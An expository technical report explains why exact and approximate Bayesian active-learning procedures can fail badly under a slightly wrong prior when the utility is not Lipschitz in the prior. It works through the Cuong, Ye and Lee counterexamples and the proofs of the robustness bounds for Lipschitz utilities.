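# Why non-Lipschitz utility functions can make even exact algorithms fragile to small changes in the prior

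## Choosing under a prior, and how a wrong prior is scored

Bayesian decision theory is the standard account of how to choose when the facts are uncertain. The chooser lists the ways the world might be, assigns each a probability, and takes the action with the highest expected value. The *prior* is the set of probabilities assigned before any evidence comes in. People usually base it on old data, expert opinion or convenience, and it rarely matches the true distribution of the unknown. They usually hope that a slightly wrong prior leads to only a slightly worse choice.

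*Robustness of Bayesian Pool-based Active Learning Against Prior Misspecification* (Cuong, Ye and Lee, 2016) proves that a small error in the prior causes only a small loss for a large class of problems, those whose utility is *Lipschitz continuous*. This means there is a limit on how fast the utility can change as the prior changes. Without that limit, even a procedure that optimises perfectly for the prior it receives can lose everything there was to gain. The paper studies active learning, a branch of machine learning in which every part of the problem is finite and easy to write down.

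### Labels bought one at a time

A program that sorts medical scans learns from scans that doctors have examined and labelled one by one. Tron, Celisse and colleagues (2026), in *k-Volume*, give this as a typical case in which labels, not data, are the bottleneck. In *active learning*, the program chooses which examples to send for labelling. In the *pool-based* version, it has a finite pool of unlabelled examples and can request labels for only k of them, where k is the budget. Tong and Koller (2001) used such a pool in *Support Vector Machine Active Learning with Applications to Text Classification*, and the setup has hardly changed since.

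A *hypothesis* is a complete labelling of the pool. With two possible labels and 20 scans, there are 2^20 hypotheses, a little over a million. The true labelling is drawn at random from the prior. Although each hypothesis fixes every label, this setup also allows for noisy labels, because the prior can represent the noise. *Near-Optimality and Robustness of Greedy Algorithms for Bayesian Pool-Based Active Learning* (Cuong, 2015) converts any probabilistic model of the labels into a prior over complete labellings that gives every sequence of labels the same probability as the model does.

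The list of hypotheses contains every possible labelling, so it always includes the true one. A wrong prior therefore differs from a misspecified model, which *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) defines as one that cannot reproduce the true relationship between inputs and outputs under any setting of its parameters. Here, the prior can be wrong only in the weights it gives the hypotheses.

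Suppose a pool contains two scans, A and B, and the prior gives probability 0.4 to "no tumour in either", 0.3 to "tumour in A only", 0.2 to "tumour in B only" and 0.1 to "tumour in both". The program asks about A, and the doctor finds a tumour. *Bayes' rule* turns the prior into a *posterior*, the probabilities after the evidence. When each hypothesis fixes every label, applying the rule means removing the hypotheses that contradict the doctor's finding and rescaling the rest to sum to one. "A only" and "both" remain, with prior probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. These total 0.4, so the posterior probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25.

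The surviving hypotheses form the *version space*. It can only shrink, because a hypothesis that a label has eliminated never comes back, as *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) notes in a proof.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing which example to query next, given the labels seen so far. We can draw it as a tree with a query at each node and a branch for each possible answer. A budget of k allows a tree k queries deep. The best second query may depend on the first answer, so we compare whole trees rather than fixed lists of examples.

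### What a policy is worth

When every labelling has some positive probability, a learner must query the entire pool to be certain which one is true, as Cuong, Lee and Ye point out in *Near-optimal Adaptive Pool-based Active Learning with General Loss*. A learner with a limited query budget therefore needs a measure of partial progress. This measure is the *utility*, written f_p(S, h), a non-negative number that measures the value of having queried the examples S when the true labelling is h. The subscript p means that the utility may also depend on the prior.

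A common choice is *version space reduction*, the share of prior probability that the answers eliminate:

f_p(S, h) = 1 − p(labellings that agree with h on S)

In the two-scan pool, the prior probability that scan A has a tumour is 0.4. If A has one, querying it eliminates the other 0.6 of the probability, so the utility is 0.6. If A is clear, the utility is 0.4.

The utility belongs to one truth, and the learner does not know the truth. There are two usual ways to turn it into a single figure for a policy π. Write S(π, h) for the examples that π ends up querying when h is true. The *average-case value* weights the utilities by the prior, and the *worst-case value* takes the lowest of them:

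average-case value of π under p = Σ_h p(h) · f_p(S(π, h), h)

worst-case value of π under p = min_h f_p(S(π, h), h)

With a budget of one, querying A has an average-case value of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 and a worst-case value of 0.4. Scan B has a tumour with probability 0.3, and the same calculations give 0.42 and 0.3, so A is the better query by both measures.

The minimum in the worst-case value runs over all labellings, including those with prior probability zero, and theorems depend on this choice. Cuong, Lee and Ye proved in 2014 that a simple greedy policy, which always takes the query with the best guaranteed immediate gain, secures at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best worst-case value for a broad family of utilities. They warn in a footnote that the result may fail if the minimum covers fewer labellings. Tang (2021), in *Robust Adaptive Submodular Maximization*, takes the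 minimum only over labellings with positive probability and constructs a case in which the greedy policy does arbitrarily badly.

Tang's case has three items, of which the policy may pick two. The first is always worth a tiny amount ε. The second and third are each worth 1 when they work and 0 when they fail, and the prior rules out that both fail, so picking both guarantees 1. The greedy policy compares only what the next pick guarantees, which is ε for the first item and 0 for either of the others. It therefore takes the first item and can end with ε in total. If the minimum also includes the labellings in which both the second and third items fail, picking those two no longer guarantees anything. The best possible guarantee falls to ε, and the greedy policy attains it. The case is better read as a demonstration of why the footnote is there than as a refutation of the 2014 theorem, which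 is how Tang presents it.

Taking the minimum over every labelling, including those with zero probability, also helps in studying wrong priors, because the prior can then affect a policy's worst-case value only through the utility. If the minimum covered only labellings with positive probability, raising one labelling's probability from zero to one in a billion would add it to the minimum, and the worst-case value could drop sharply even if the utility ignored the prior.

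### Computed from one prior, scored under another

An *exact procedure* takes a prior and returns a policy with the highest possible value under that prior. If several policies tie, it may return any of them. Exact procedures are mostly a theoretical benchmark, because finding the best tree of queries is computationally intractable in general. Practical methods are *α-approximate*, meaning that for every prior they return a policy worth at least a fraction α of the best possible under it. Here α is between 0 and 1, and an exact procedure has α = 1. The maximum Gibbs error algorithm, for instance, queries the example on which a label drawn at random from current beliefs is most likely to be wrong. It achieves α = 1 − 1/e for the average-case value of version space reduction.

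Both guarantees are relative to the prior given to the procedure, so they don't cover what happens when that prior is wrong. The *true prior*, p0, is the distribution that generates the labelling, and the *assumed prior*, p1, is the one the procedure uses. Cuong and colleagues test a procedure by computing its policy from p1, scoring that policy under p0, and comparing the score with that of the best policy for p0. The average-case score uses p0 both to weight the hypotheses and inside the utility, while the worst-case score uses it only inside the utility.

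Suppose the prior used so far is the assumed one, and the true prior swaps two of its entries, giving probability 0.2 to "tumour in A only" and 0.3 to "tumour in B only". The two possible queries then have the following values.

| Query | Average, assumed prior | Worst, assumed prior | Average, true prior | Worst, true prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan A | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Scan B | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

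An exact procedure that uses the assumed prior will query A. Under the true prior, querying A is worth 0.42 on average and querying B is worth 0.48, so using the wrong prior loses an eighth of the attainable value. In the worst case, it loses a quarter. Whether such losses are tolerable depends on how wrong the prior was, so we need to measure the distance between the assumed and true priors.

The measure in the 2016 paper is the *ℓ1 distance*, the sum over hypotheses of the absolute differences in probability:

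‖p1 − p0‖ = Σ_h |p1(h) − p0(h)|

In the example, two entries differ by 0.1 each and the others agree, so the ℓ1 distance is 0.2. Many authors prefer the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors assign to any single event. Here it is 0.1, attained for example by the event that scan A shows a tumour. On a finite list of hypotheses, total variation is half the ℓ1 distance, because any probability removed from one hypothesis must be added to another, and the ℓ1 sum counts it twice. The ℓ1 distance is at most 2, which it reaches when no hypothesis has positive probability under both priors.

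A procedure is *fragile* if it can lose a fixed share of the attainable value no matter how small this distance is. The table cannot show whether a procedure is fragile because it covers only one pair of priors. To test for fragility, we have to move the assumed prior toward the true one and see whether the loss shrinks as the distance does.

In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021), Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues apply the same kind of test to bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among actions whose average rewards it does not know. They draw the rewards from one prior and run the learner on another. They mainly compare the result with that of the same algorithm run on the correct prior. Even with the correct prior, that algorithm may not be the best policy available, so a small loss by their measure does not by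 itself mean the result is close to optimal.

### Why the prior appears inside the utility

In ordinary expected utility theory, an action a has a payoff u(a, s) in each state of the world s, and its expected utility is the sum of p(s) · u(a, s) over all states, where p is the prior. Changing the prior changes the weights p(s) but not the payoffs. For example, treating a patient who has a tumour does the same amount of good however likely the doctor thought the tumour was. The same is true of the bandit rewards, because an action's reward depends on the environment and the learner's beliefs affect only which action it takes.

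Active learning is different because its queries are meant to gain information. Version space reduction measures how much uncertainty a query removes, which depends on how the prior distributes probability. If scan A has a tumour and the program asks about A, the answer eliminates 0.6 of the probability under the assumed prior and 0.7 under the true prior. The utility differs even though the query, the truth and the doctor's answer are the same.

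As long as everyone works from the true prior, the utility's dependence on the prior does no harm and is easy to overlook. Cuong leaves the prior out of the notation for most of the thesis and adds the subscript in f_p only in the chapter on robustness, where there are two priors and it matters which one the utility depends on.

### Lipschitz in the prior, Lipschitz in the state

A function is *Lipschitz continuous* if there is a constant L such that changing the input by any distance d changes the output by at most L times d. A straight line of slope 3 satisfies this with L = 3. The square root has no jumps, but no L works for it, because a small enough step from zero changes the output by more than L times the step. Moving from 0 to 0.0001 raises the square root by 0.01, which is 100 times the step, and moving from 0 to 0.00000001 raises it by 10,000 times the step.

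The condition in the 2016 theorems applies this to the prior. A utility is *Lipschitz in the prior* if there is one constant L such that, for every set of queries S, every truth h and every pair of priors p and p′,

|f_p(S, h) − f_p′(S, h)| ≤ L · ‖p − p′‖

Version space reduction satisfies the Lipschitz condition. It changes only as the probability of one event changes, and Cuong and colleagues use L = 1 for it. L = 1/2 would also work, because no event's probability can change by more than the total variation distance. The example reaches that limit, since the utility moved from 0.6 to 0.7 while the prior moved by 0.2. A payoff that does not depend on the prior satisfies the condition with L = 0.

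Much of decision theory and statistics uses "Lipschitz" for a different property. A payoff is *Lipschitz in the state* if, for any fixed action, changing the state of the world by a distance d changes the payoff by at most a constant times d. This requires a distance between states, such as a difference in weight or temperature. The property matters when one measures the gap between priors by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

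A payoff that is Lipschitz in the state need not be Lipschitz in the prior, or vice versa. Suppose a bridge carries any lorry of up to 40 tonnes and collapses under a heavier one. The payoff from sending a lorry across jumps at 40 tonnes, so it is not Lipschitz in the state. It is Lipschitz in the prior, because it does not depend on what the engineer believed about the load. Suppose instead that a contract pays a forecaster a fixed bonus whenever the forecaster's probability of a flood exceeds 10%, whether or not the river floods. That payoff is constant in the state but jumps when the forecaster's probability crosses 10%, so it is Lipschitz in the state but not in the prior.

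## An exact choice that loses everything after a small change in the prior

Cuong and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 of their 2016 paper that even an exact algorithm can fail completely after a small change in the prior if the utility jumps with that change, as the forecaster's bonus does. Cuong's 2015 thesis contains the positive theorems for Lipschitz utilities but no counterexample for non-Lipschitz ones.

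### What the theorem rules out

Anyone who works from a slightly wrong prior would like a guarantee of this form:

value obtained ≥ α · (best attainable value) − C · ‖p1 − p0‖

Both values are computed under the true prior. Here α is the guaranteed fraction of the optimum, and C is the loss allowed per unit of distance between the priors. The guarantee might hold only for distances below some limit ε. The positive theorems have this form, with constants that depend on the utility.

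Theorem 3 says that for some problems no constants will do. There is an active learning problem with a non-Lipschitz utility such that, for any positive C, α and ε, we can find an assumed prior p1 at a distance between 0 and ε from the true prior, and an exact procedure A*, with

value of A*(p1) under p0 < α · (best attainable value under p0) − C · ‖p1 − p0‖

There is one version for average-case value and another for worst-case value.

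This is a strong statement because the problem and its true prior are fixed before the constants, so the same problem is a counterexample to every guarantee of this form, however weak. A weak guarantee has a small α, a large C and a small ε. For example, it might ensure only 1% of the attainable value, minus 1,000 times the distance, and only for distances below 0.0001. In the example that proves the theorem, the attainable value is 1 and the procedure gets 0. At a distance of 0.000004, the guarantee would ensure at least 0.01 − 0.004 = 0.006, so it is false.

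The proof gives slightly more than the theorem states. The loss stays at 1 however small the distance between the priors becomes, so any allowance that shrinks to zero with the distance fails, including C times its square root.

### A utility that counts hypotheses

The utility in the proof is a count:

f_p(S, h) = the number of hypotheses h′ that have p(h′) > μ and disagree with h somewhere on S

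Here μ is a small threshold, possibly zero. Unlike version space reduction, this utility gives a weight of one to every eliminated hypothesis whose prior probability exceeds μ. When μ = 0, it is the number of hypotheses removed from the version space, and Cuong and colleagues call it "a reasonable utility to maximize for AL".

Some existing systems count this way. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that asks a user multiple-choice questions to find out which of many candidate programs the user wants. The tool scores each question by the share of candidates that the least helpful answer would eliminate, counting every candidate equally, minus a penalty for complicated wording. *Approximate Optimal Active Learning of Decision Trees* (Huang and Jin, 2025) describes a method that reconstructs a hidden decision tree by asking for its output on chosen inputs.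 Each input splits the remaining trees into those that output 0 and those that output 1, and the method picks the input whose smaller group is largest. With five features and four levels of questions, there are about 2 × 10^15 trees, so the method estimates the two counts instead of listing the trees.

Neither system as it stands is an instance of Theorem 3, because neither uses a probability to decide which candidates count. A count over a fixed list does not depend on the prior, so it is Lipschitz in the prior with L = 0. The Lipschitz property can fail when a probability cut-off decides who is on the list.

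*Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (Nguyen, Hoffman and McCormick, 2025) uses a related kind of cut-off. It chooses queries by the disagreement within a committee of models, and a model can join only if its loss is within ε of the best model's loss. Each distinct pattern of predictions among the members gets one vote. *REALITrees* (2026) admits decision trees by a similar rule and notes that at ε = 0 the committee shrinks to the exactly optimal trees, which it equates with the classical version space. The theorem does not cover these cut-offs directly, because they apply to a loss and the score measures disagreement. But a tiny change can still take a model from no vote to a full one, which is the feature that matters below. A cut-off can be worth using despite this because it removes mediocre models, which, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, can in large numbers cause difficulties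 even for a method that weights each model by its probability.

### Four hypotheses and one query

The pool in the proof has two examples, x0 and x1, each with label 0 or 1, which gives four hypotheses. The number δ is small and positive.

| Hypothesis | Label of x0 | Label of x1 | True prior | Assumed prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 − μ | 1/2 − μ − δ |
| h2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 − μ | 1/2 − μ − δ |
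| h3 | 0 | 1 | μ | μ + δ |
| h4 | 1 | 1 | μ | μ + δ |

Each of the four probabilities differs by δ, so the ℓ1 distance between the priors is 4δ. The budget allows one query, so the two possible policies are to ask about x0 and to ask about x1.

Under the assumed prior, every hypothesis has a probability above μ, so all four count. Two of them give x0 the label 0 and two give it the label 1, so asking about x0 rules out two hypotheses whatever the answer. The same holds for x1. The average-case value of either query is therefore

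2(1/2 − μ − δ) + 2(1/2 − μ − δ) + 2(μ + δ) + 2(μ + δ) = 2

and the worst-case value is also 2. Both queries are optimal under the assumed prior, and an exact procedure may return either. Let A* be one that returns x1.

Under the true prior, h3 and h4 have probability exactly μ. The utility counts only hypotheses with probability greater than μ, so only h1 and h2 remain. These two disagree about x0 and agree about x1. The utility of each query now depends on which hypothesis is true, as follows.

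| True labelling | Utility of asking about x0 | Utility of asking about x1 |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 0 |
| h2 | 1 | 0 |
| h3 | 1 | 2 |
| h4 | 1 | 2 |

Asking about x0 always eliminates exactly one of h1 and h2, so it is worth 1 on average and 1 in the worst case. If h1 or h2 is true, asking about x1 eliminates nothing that counts. Its worst-case value is therefore 0. Its average-case value is

0(1/2 − μ) + 0(1/2 − μ) + 2μ + 2μ = 4μ

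which is 0 when μ = 0.

The paper sets μ = 0 for the average case because, with a positive threshold, x1 would keep an average value of 4μ. The procedure would still be fragile, since it would lose all but a fraction 4μ of the attainable value, but a guarantee of less than that fraction would hold.

The worst-case value of x1 is 0 at any threshold μ. The paper makes μ very small but positive, although the arithmetic would also work at μ = 0. A positive μ makes all four hypotheses possible under the true prior, so nobody can attribute the failure to impossible hypotheses.

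To finish the proof, take any C, α and ε. The procedure A* obtains 0, while the best attainable value is 1. The assumed prior is close enough if 4δ < ε, and the promised value is positive if C · 4δ < α. Any δ smaller than both ε/4 and α/(4C) satisfies both conditions, so the guarantee fails.

At μ = 0, the label of x1 is certain to be 0 under the true prior, while the label of x0 is equally likely to take either value and determines which of the only two possibilities is true. The program can query only one label, and it learns nothing because it queries x1.

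### The objection that the proof needs a tie

The theorem establishes only that some exact procedure fails, and the proof depends on being free to choose that procedure. Both queries are optimal under the assumed prior, so a procedure that broke the tie in favour of x0 would also be exact, and it would lose nothing. One could therefore suspect that the example shows little more than bad luck in breaking ties.

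The tie occurs whenever every example has two possible labels and every labelling clears the threshold. Exactly half of the labellings then give any particular example the label 0, so the first query rules out half of them, whichever example it concerns and whatever the probabilities are. A small change to the assumed prior in the four-hypothesis example therefore does not break the tie.

A tie alone also does no harm. If policy values changed gradually with the prior, two policies that tied under the assumed prior would have almost the same value under the true one, and it would hardly matter which one the procedure returned. In the example, both policies are worth 2 under the assumed prior, but under the true prior one is worth 1 and the other 0.

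Still, the objection is fair for the published example. The following variant answers it by removing the tie. This variant was constructed for this report and does not come from the 2016 paper.

There are again two examples and one query, but the labels now run from 0 to 4. We write each hypothesis as a pair, with the label of x0 first and the label of x1 second, and set μ = 0. Both priors give probability zero to all but six of the 25 pairs.

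| Hypothesis | True prior | Assumed prior | Assumed prior at δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 − 2δ | 0.498 |
| (1, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 − 2δ | 0.498 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | δ | 0.001 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | δ | 0.001 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | δ | 0.001 |
| (0, 4) | 0 | δ | 0.001 |

Two probabilities differ by 2δ and four differ by δ, which makes the ℓ1 distance 8δ.

Under the assumed prior, all six hypotheses count. Suppose the program asks about x0. The answer is 0 with probability 1/2 + 2δ, and it rules out only (1, 0). The answer is 1 with probability 1/2 − 2δ, and it rules out the other five. The average-case value is

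1 · (1/2 + 2δ) + 5 · (1/2 − 2δ) = 3 − 8δ

Suppose it asks about x1 instead. The answer is 0 with probability 1 − 4δ, and it rules out the four hypotheses in which x1 has some other label. Any of the answers 1 to 4 leaves a single hypothesis standing and rules out five. These answers have a combined probability of 4δ, so the average-case value is

4 · (1 − 4δ) + 5 · 4δ = 4 + 4δ

The worst-case values are the smallest counts, 1 for x0 and 4 for x1. The 19 pairs with probability zero do not lower either minimum, because a label of 2, 3 or 4 for x0 would rule out all six hypotheses, and every possible label of x1 already occurs among the six.

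Under the true prior, only (0, 0) and (1, 0) count. Asking about x0 eliminates one of them, so it is worth 1 on average. It is also worth 1 in the worst case, because the impossible labels 2, 3 and 4 would eliminate both. Asking about x1 always yields the answer 0 and eliminates neither, so it is worth 0 both on average and in the worst case. The figures below are for δ = 0.001, which gives a distance of 0.008.

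| Query | Average, assumed prior | Worst, assumed prior | Average, true prior | Worst, true prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x0 | 2.992 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 | 4.004 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Now x1 is the only optimal query under the assumed prior, so every exact procedure chooses it and loses everything. The two queries do not approach a tie as δ shrinks, because x1 leads by 1 + 12δ in the average case and by 3 in the worst case.

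The variant also makes many approximate procedures fail. Under the assumed prior, x0 has less than three quarters of the average-case value of x1 and exactly a quarter of its worst-case value. A procedure that guarantees at least three quarters of the best average-case value, or more than a quarter of the best worst-case value, cannot return x0. A procedure with the familiar guarantee of 1 − 1/e, about 63%, must therefore choose the wrong query in the worst-case version, though it need not in the average-case one.

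### How negligible hypotheses take over the count

The probabilities used by the procedure in the variant are not seriously wrong. It assigns probability 0.996 to the answer 0 for x1, and that is the answer it gets. Querying x1 scores well because this expected answer eliminates four hypotheses, and the utility does not take into account that their combined probability is only 0.004. The answer 0 for x0 eliminates only one hypothesis, but that hypothesis has probability 0.498. A utility that weighted hypotheses by their probability, as version space reduction does, would be higher for x0.

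A hypothesis with probability one in a billion counts for as much as one with probability one half, but a hypothesis with probability zero counts for nothing. In the four-hypothesis example, with h1 true, asking about x1 has utility 2 under the assumed prior and 0 under the true one. The priors are 4δ apart, so the change in utility is 2/(4δ) times the distance between them. This ratio is 500 at δ = 0.001 and 500,000 at δ = 0.000001. It grows without bound as δ approaches zero, so no Lipschitz constant works for every δ.

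Exact optimisation does worse here than tossing a coin between x0 and x1, which would obtain 1/2 on average under the true prior. The exact procedure obtains 0 because it picks the query that gains most from the four negligible hypotheses, which have probability zero under the true prior.

The failure occurs even though the count in the variant cannot exceed six, so it does not depend on large or unbounded utilities. Dividing the count by the number of candidates, as Barnaby and colleagues do for their score, does not prevent it either. At δ = 0.001, the average share of candidates eliminated is 0.50 for x0 and 0.67 for x1 under the assumed prior, but 0.5 for x0 and 0 for x1 under the true prior.

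### Priors on the threshold

In both examples, some hypotheses have probability exactly equal to the threshold μ under the true prior, so the slightest increase brings them into the count. If no hypothesis has probability exactly μ, a small enough change in the prior doesn't affect the count. Let m be the gap between μ and the closest probability. No single probability can change by more than half the ℓ1 distance between the true and assumed priors, so if that distance is less than 2m, the same hypotheses exceed the threshold under both priors and the utility is identical.

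In that region, a wrong prior cannot affect any policy's worst-case value, because that value depends on the prior only through the utility. A wrong prior can affect the average-case value through the weights, but only in proportion to its distance from the true prior. Cuong and colleagues remark more generally that their positive theorems need the Lipschitz condition only near the true prior, as long as the assumed prior is also near it.

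This limits the theorem but doesn't remove the problem. Every prior off the threshold has a safe distance, but that distance depends on the prior and can be arbitrarily small. Suppose, in the example with four hypotheses and μ = 0.01, that the true prior gives h3 and h4 probability 0.0099 each, and h1 and h2 probability 0.4901 each. No hypothesis is exactly on the threshold, and moving the prior by a distance of less than 0.0002 doesn't change the count. But if the assumed prior gives h3 and h4 probability 0.0101 each, and h1 and h2 probability 0.4899 each, all four count and the two queries tie at 2. The distance between the priors is only 0.0008, yet a procedure that returns x1 loses the whole worst-case value. If h3 and h4 each had probability 0.00999 in the true prior and 0.01001 in the assumed one, the same loss would occur at a tenth of that distance.

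How much this matters in practice depends on how often true priors lie on or near the threshold. If μ is positive, a prior would equal the threshold only by coincidence. But real errors in a prior have some definite size, so a prior can cause trouble whenever it lies within that error of the threshold, and the problem matters more if many hypotheses have priors that close. Choosing a different μ only changes which priors are vulnerable. Proposals to ignore very improbable outcomes face a similar objection, and Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* lists the arbitrariness of the cut-off among the main objections to them.

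At μ = 0, the dangerous priors are those that rule out at least one labelling, and these are common. Suppose a pool contains 20 scans showing shadows of different sizes, where every shadow above a certain size is a tumour and every smaller one is harmless. The cut-off size is unknown, and all 21 ways of dividing the ranked scans are equally likely. Then only 21 of the 1,048,576 labellings are possible, and all the others have probability 0, which is exactly the threshold.

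With one query, the program should ask about a scan near the middle of the ranking, which rules out at least 10 of the 21 labellings and about 10.5 on average. Now suppose the assumed prior also allows each label to be wrong, independently, with a probability of one in a million. This follows the common and sensible advice never to give probability zero to anything that could conceivably happen. The ℓ1 distance between the two priors is at most 0.00004. But all 1,048,576 labellings now have positive probability, and any first query rules out exactly half of them, so the count is the same for every scan. An exact algorithm may therefore ask about the largest shadow, which under the true prior rules out 1 labelling in the worst case and about 1.9 on average. This loses 90% of the attainable worst-case value and more than 80% of the attainable average.

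A careful programmer would probably break this tie sensibly, and the loss here is not total. But the example requires only a structured problem, a small allowance for noise and a counting utility, not a contrived prior.

### Non-Lipschitz utilities that do no harm

Theorem 3 states that an exact procedure fails on some problem with a non-Lipschitz utility, but not every such utility causes failure. Suppose we add to version space reduction a bonus equal to the number of hypotheses whose probability exceeds μ. The resulting utility jumps whenever a hypothesis crosses the threshold, so it is not Lipschitz in the prior. But the bonus is the same for every policy and every true hypothesis. It raises all average-case and worst-case values by the same amount, so it changes neither the best policy nor the amount lost by choosing another. A small error in the prior therefore causes no greater loss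 than it would under version space reduction alone.

A jump in the utility causes fragility only if it changes how policies compare with one another. It does in the four-hypothesis example, where moving from the assumed prior to the true one lowers the worst-case value of x0 from 2 to 1 and that of x1 from 2 to 0. A utility can also violate the Lipschitz condition without jumping, as entropy does, but the proof of Theorem 3 does not apply to that case.

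## Why a Lipschitz utility limits the loss

If a utility is Lipschitz in the prior, every policy's value changes gradually as the prior changes, so a policy that does well under the assumed prior must do almost as well under a true prior close to it. Cuong and colleagues use this idea to prove two theorems, one for average-case value and one for worst-case value. Each guarantees a fraction α of the attainable value, minus a constant times the distance between the priors. This kind of guarantee fails for the counting utility.

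V_p(π) denotes the average-case value of a policy π under the prior p, W_p(π) its worst-case value, and d the ℓ1 distance ‖p1 − p0‖.

### The average-case theorem

Theorem 1 assumes that the utility is Lipschitz in the prior with constant L and never exceeds a number M. If A is an α-approximate procedure for average-case value, then for every true prior p0 and every assumed prior p1,

V_p0(A(p1)) ≥ α · max_π V_p0(π) − (α + 1)(L + M) · d

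Here A(p1) is the policy that A returns when it receives p1.

The proof starts with a single fixed policy π and asks how far its value can move when the prior moves. The prior affects the value in two ways, through the utility and through the weights on the hypotheses. We can separate the two by changing one at a time:

V_p0(π) − V_p1(π) = Σ_h p0(h) · [f_p0(S(π, h), h) − f_p1(S(π, h), h)] + Σ_h [p0(h) − p1(h)] · f_p1(S(π, h), h)

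The sum with the square brackets around the utilities is an average of changes in utility. No utility changes by more than L · d, so neither does the average. The other sum keeps the utility fixed and changes the weights. Every utility lies between 0 and M, so this sum is at most M · d in size. Together, for every policy π,

|V_p0(π) − V_p1(π)| ≤ (L + M) · d

In the two-scan pool, the average-case value of querying scan A fell from 0.48 under the assumed prior to 0.42 under the true one. The change in the utility accounts for 0.04 of that fall and the change in the weights for 0.02. The distance between the two priors was 0.2 and version space reduction has L = M = 1, so the bound on the fall was 0.4.

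The rest of the proof moves from the true prior to the assumed prior and then back. Let C = L + M, and let π0 and π1 be the best policies under the true prior and the assumed prior, respectively.

- V_p0(A(p1)) ≥ V_p1(A(p1)) − C · d, because changing the prior moves the value of any policy by at most C · d.
- V_p1(A(p1)) ≥ α · V_p1(π1), because A is α-approximate under the prior it receives.
- V_p1(π1) ≥ V_p1(π0), because no policy beats π1 under the assumed prior.
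- V_p1(π0) ≥ V_p0(π0) − C · d, again because the value of a policy moves by at most C · d.

Substituting each line into the one above it gives the theorem's bound, α · V_p0(π0) − (α + 1) · C · d. The factor α + 1 appears because we subtract C · d for the policy that A returns and α · C · d for the policy we compare it with.

A well-chosen assumed prior can remove the part of the penalty that comes from comparing the assumed and true optima. *Semi-Bandit Learning for Monotone Stochastic Optimization* (2023) uses this in cost-minimisation problems. Its algorithm works from a substitute distribution whose lowest achievable cost is no higher than the true distribution's, so comparing with the true optimum adds no penalty. Similarly, in Theorem 1, if the best value under the assumed prior is at least as high as the best value under the true prior, the penalty falls from (α + 1) · C · d to C ·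 d.

The penalty depends on the budget and the pool size only through L and M, because the proof compares whole policies rather than individual queries. A proof that tracked the errors query by query would probably give a weaker bound. Golovin and Krause show in *Adaptive Submodularity* that if each choice of a greedy policy falls short of the best immediate gain by up to ε, the policy can lose up to k · ε over k queries, on top of the usual approximation factor.

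### Why the worst case needs only L

Theorem 2 is the counterpart for procedures that are α-approximate for worst-case value:

W_p0(A(p1)) ≥ α · max_π W_p0(π) − (α + 1) · L · d

We again fix a policy π, and let h* be the hypothesis for which π has its lowest utility under the assumed prior. Under the true prior, the utility of π at h* is at most L · d higher, and the worst-case value of π is at most its utility at h*. Therefore W_p0(π) ≤ W_p1(π) + L · d. Exchanging the priors in this argument gives W_p1(π) ≤ W_p0(π) + L · d, and the four steps above then prove the theorem with C = L.

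M drops out because it measured the damage from wrong weights, and a minimum has no weights. When the numbers on a list change, their minimum changes by no more than the largest change in any one of them. This argument requires the list to cover the same labellings under both priors, and it does, because the minimum is taken over every labelling, including those with probability zero.

A utility that is Lipschitz in the prior always has an upper bound, as a footnote in the 2016 paper shows. With a finite pool, the utility takes only finitely many values under a fixed reference prior, so one of them is the largest. No two priors are more than 2 apart, so the utility under any prior exceeds that value by at most 2L. As Cuong notes in the 2015 thesis, the worst-case theorem does not require an upper bound, but since every Lipschitz utility already has one, the theorem's advantage is a smaller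 penalty rather than a wider scope.

### Replacing M by M/2

The bound on the effect of wrong weights can be halved. Both priors sum to 1, so other hypotheses lose whatever probability one hypothesis gains. Moving a probability t from a hypothesis with utility u to one with utility u′ changes the average by t · (u′ − u), which is at most t · M. The total probability moved is half the ℓ1 distance d, so the average changes by at most M · d/2.

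The differences p0(h) − p1(h) sum to zero, so subtracting M/2 from every utility leaves the sum unchanged. The shifted utilities lie between −M/2 and M/2, and the bound follows. Theorem 1 therefore holds with L + M/2 in place of L + M.

This is a standard fact about total variation. *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) gives a definition equivalent to the one by events: half the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, over all functions with values between −1 and 1. How sensitive a policy's value can be to the prior therefore depends on the utility's range, the gap between its highest and lowest values. Adding 1,000 to every utility raises M by 1,000 but does not make any policy's value more sensitive to the prior.

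*Planned Restlessness* (2026), a paper on bandit problems with budgets, applies this "range-times-total-variation" bound to the reward of a fixed policy and gives an example where the reward changes by the full amount the bound allows. In the example, the learner can try an option T times, and each try gives a reward of 0 under one prior and 1 under the other. The total variation distance between the priors is 1 and the range of the total reward is T, so the bound is T, and the total reward changes by exactly T.

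### Version space reduction and two greedy algorithms

To apply the theorems, we need L and M for version space reduction, which is 1 minus the prior probability of the labellings that agree with h on S. When the prior changes from p to p′, the utility changes by as much as this probability does. That change is at most the sum of |p′(h′) − p(h′)| over the agreeing labellings, which is at most the ℓ1 distance between p and p′. So L = 1 works, and so does L = 1/2, as noted earlier. The utility is never above 1, so M = 1. The published constants therefore give L + M = 2, while the sharper ones give 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

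The *maximum Gibbs error* algorithm is a greedy method for the average case. For each example x in the pool, it computes

1 − Σ_y p_D(y; x)²

where p_D(y; x) is the current posterior probability that x has the label y, and it queries the example with the highest result. If a scan has a tumour with probability 0.4, the result is 1 − 0.16 − 0.36 = 0.48. This equals the average-case value we found for querying scan A, because an answer with probability q eliminates the remaining 1 − q.

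The *least confidence* algorithm is a greedy method for the worst case. It queries the example whose most likely label has the lowest probability. An example's most likely label is also the one that eliminates the least, so the algorithm picks the query with the largest guaranteed elimination.

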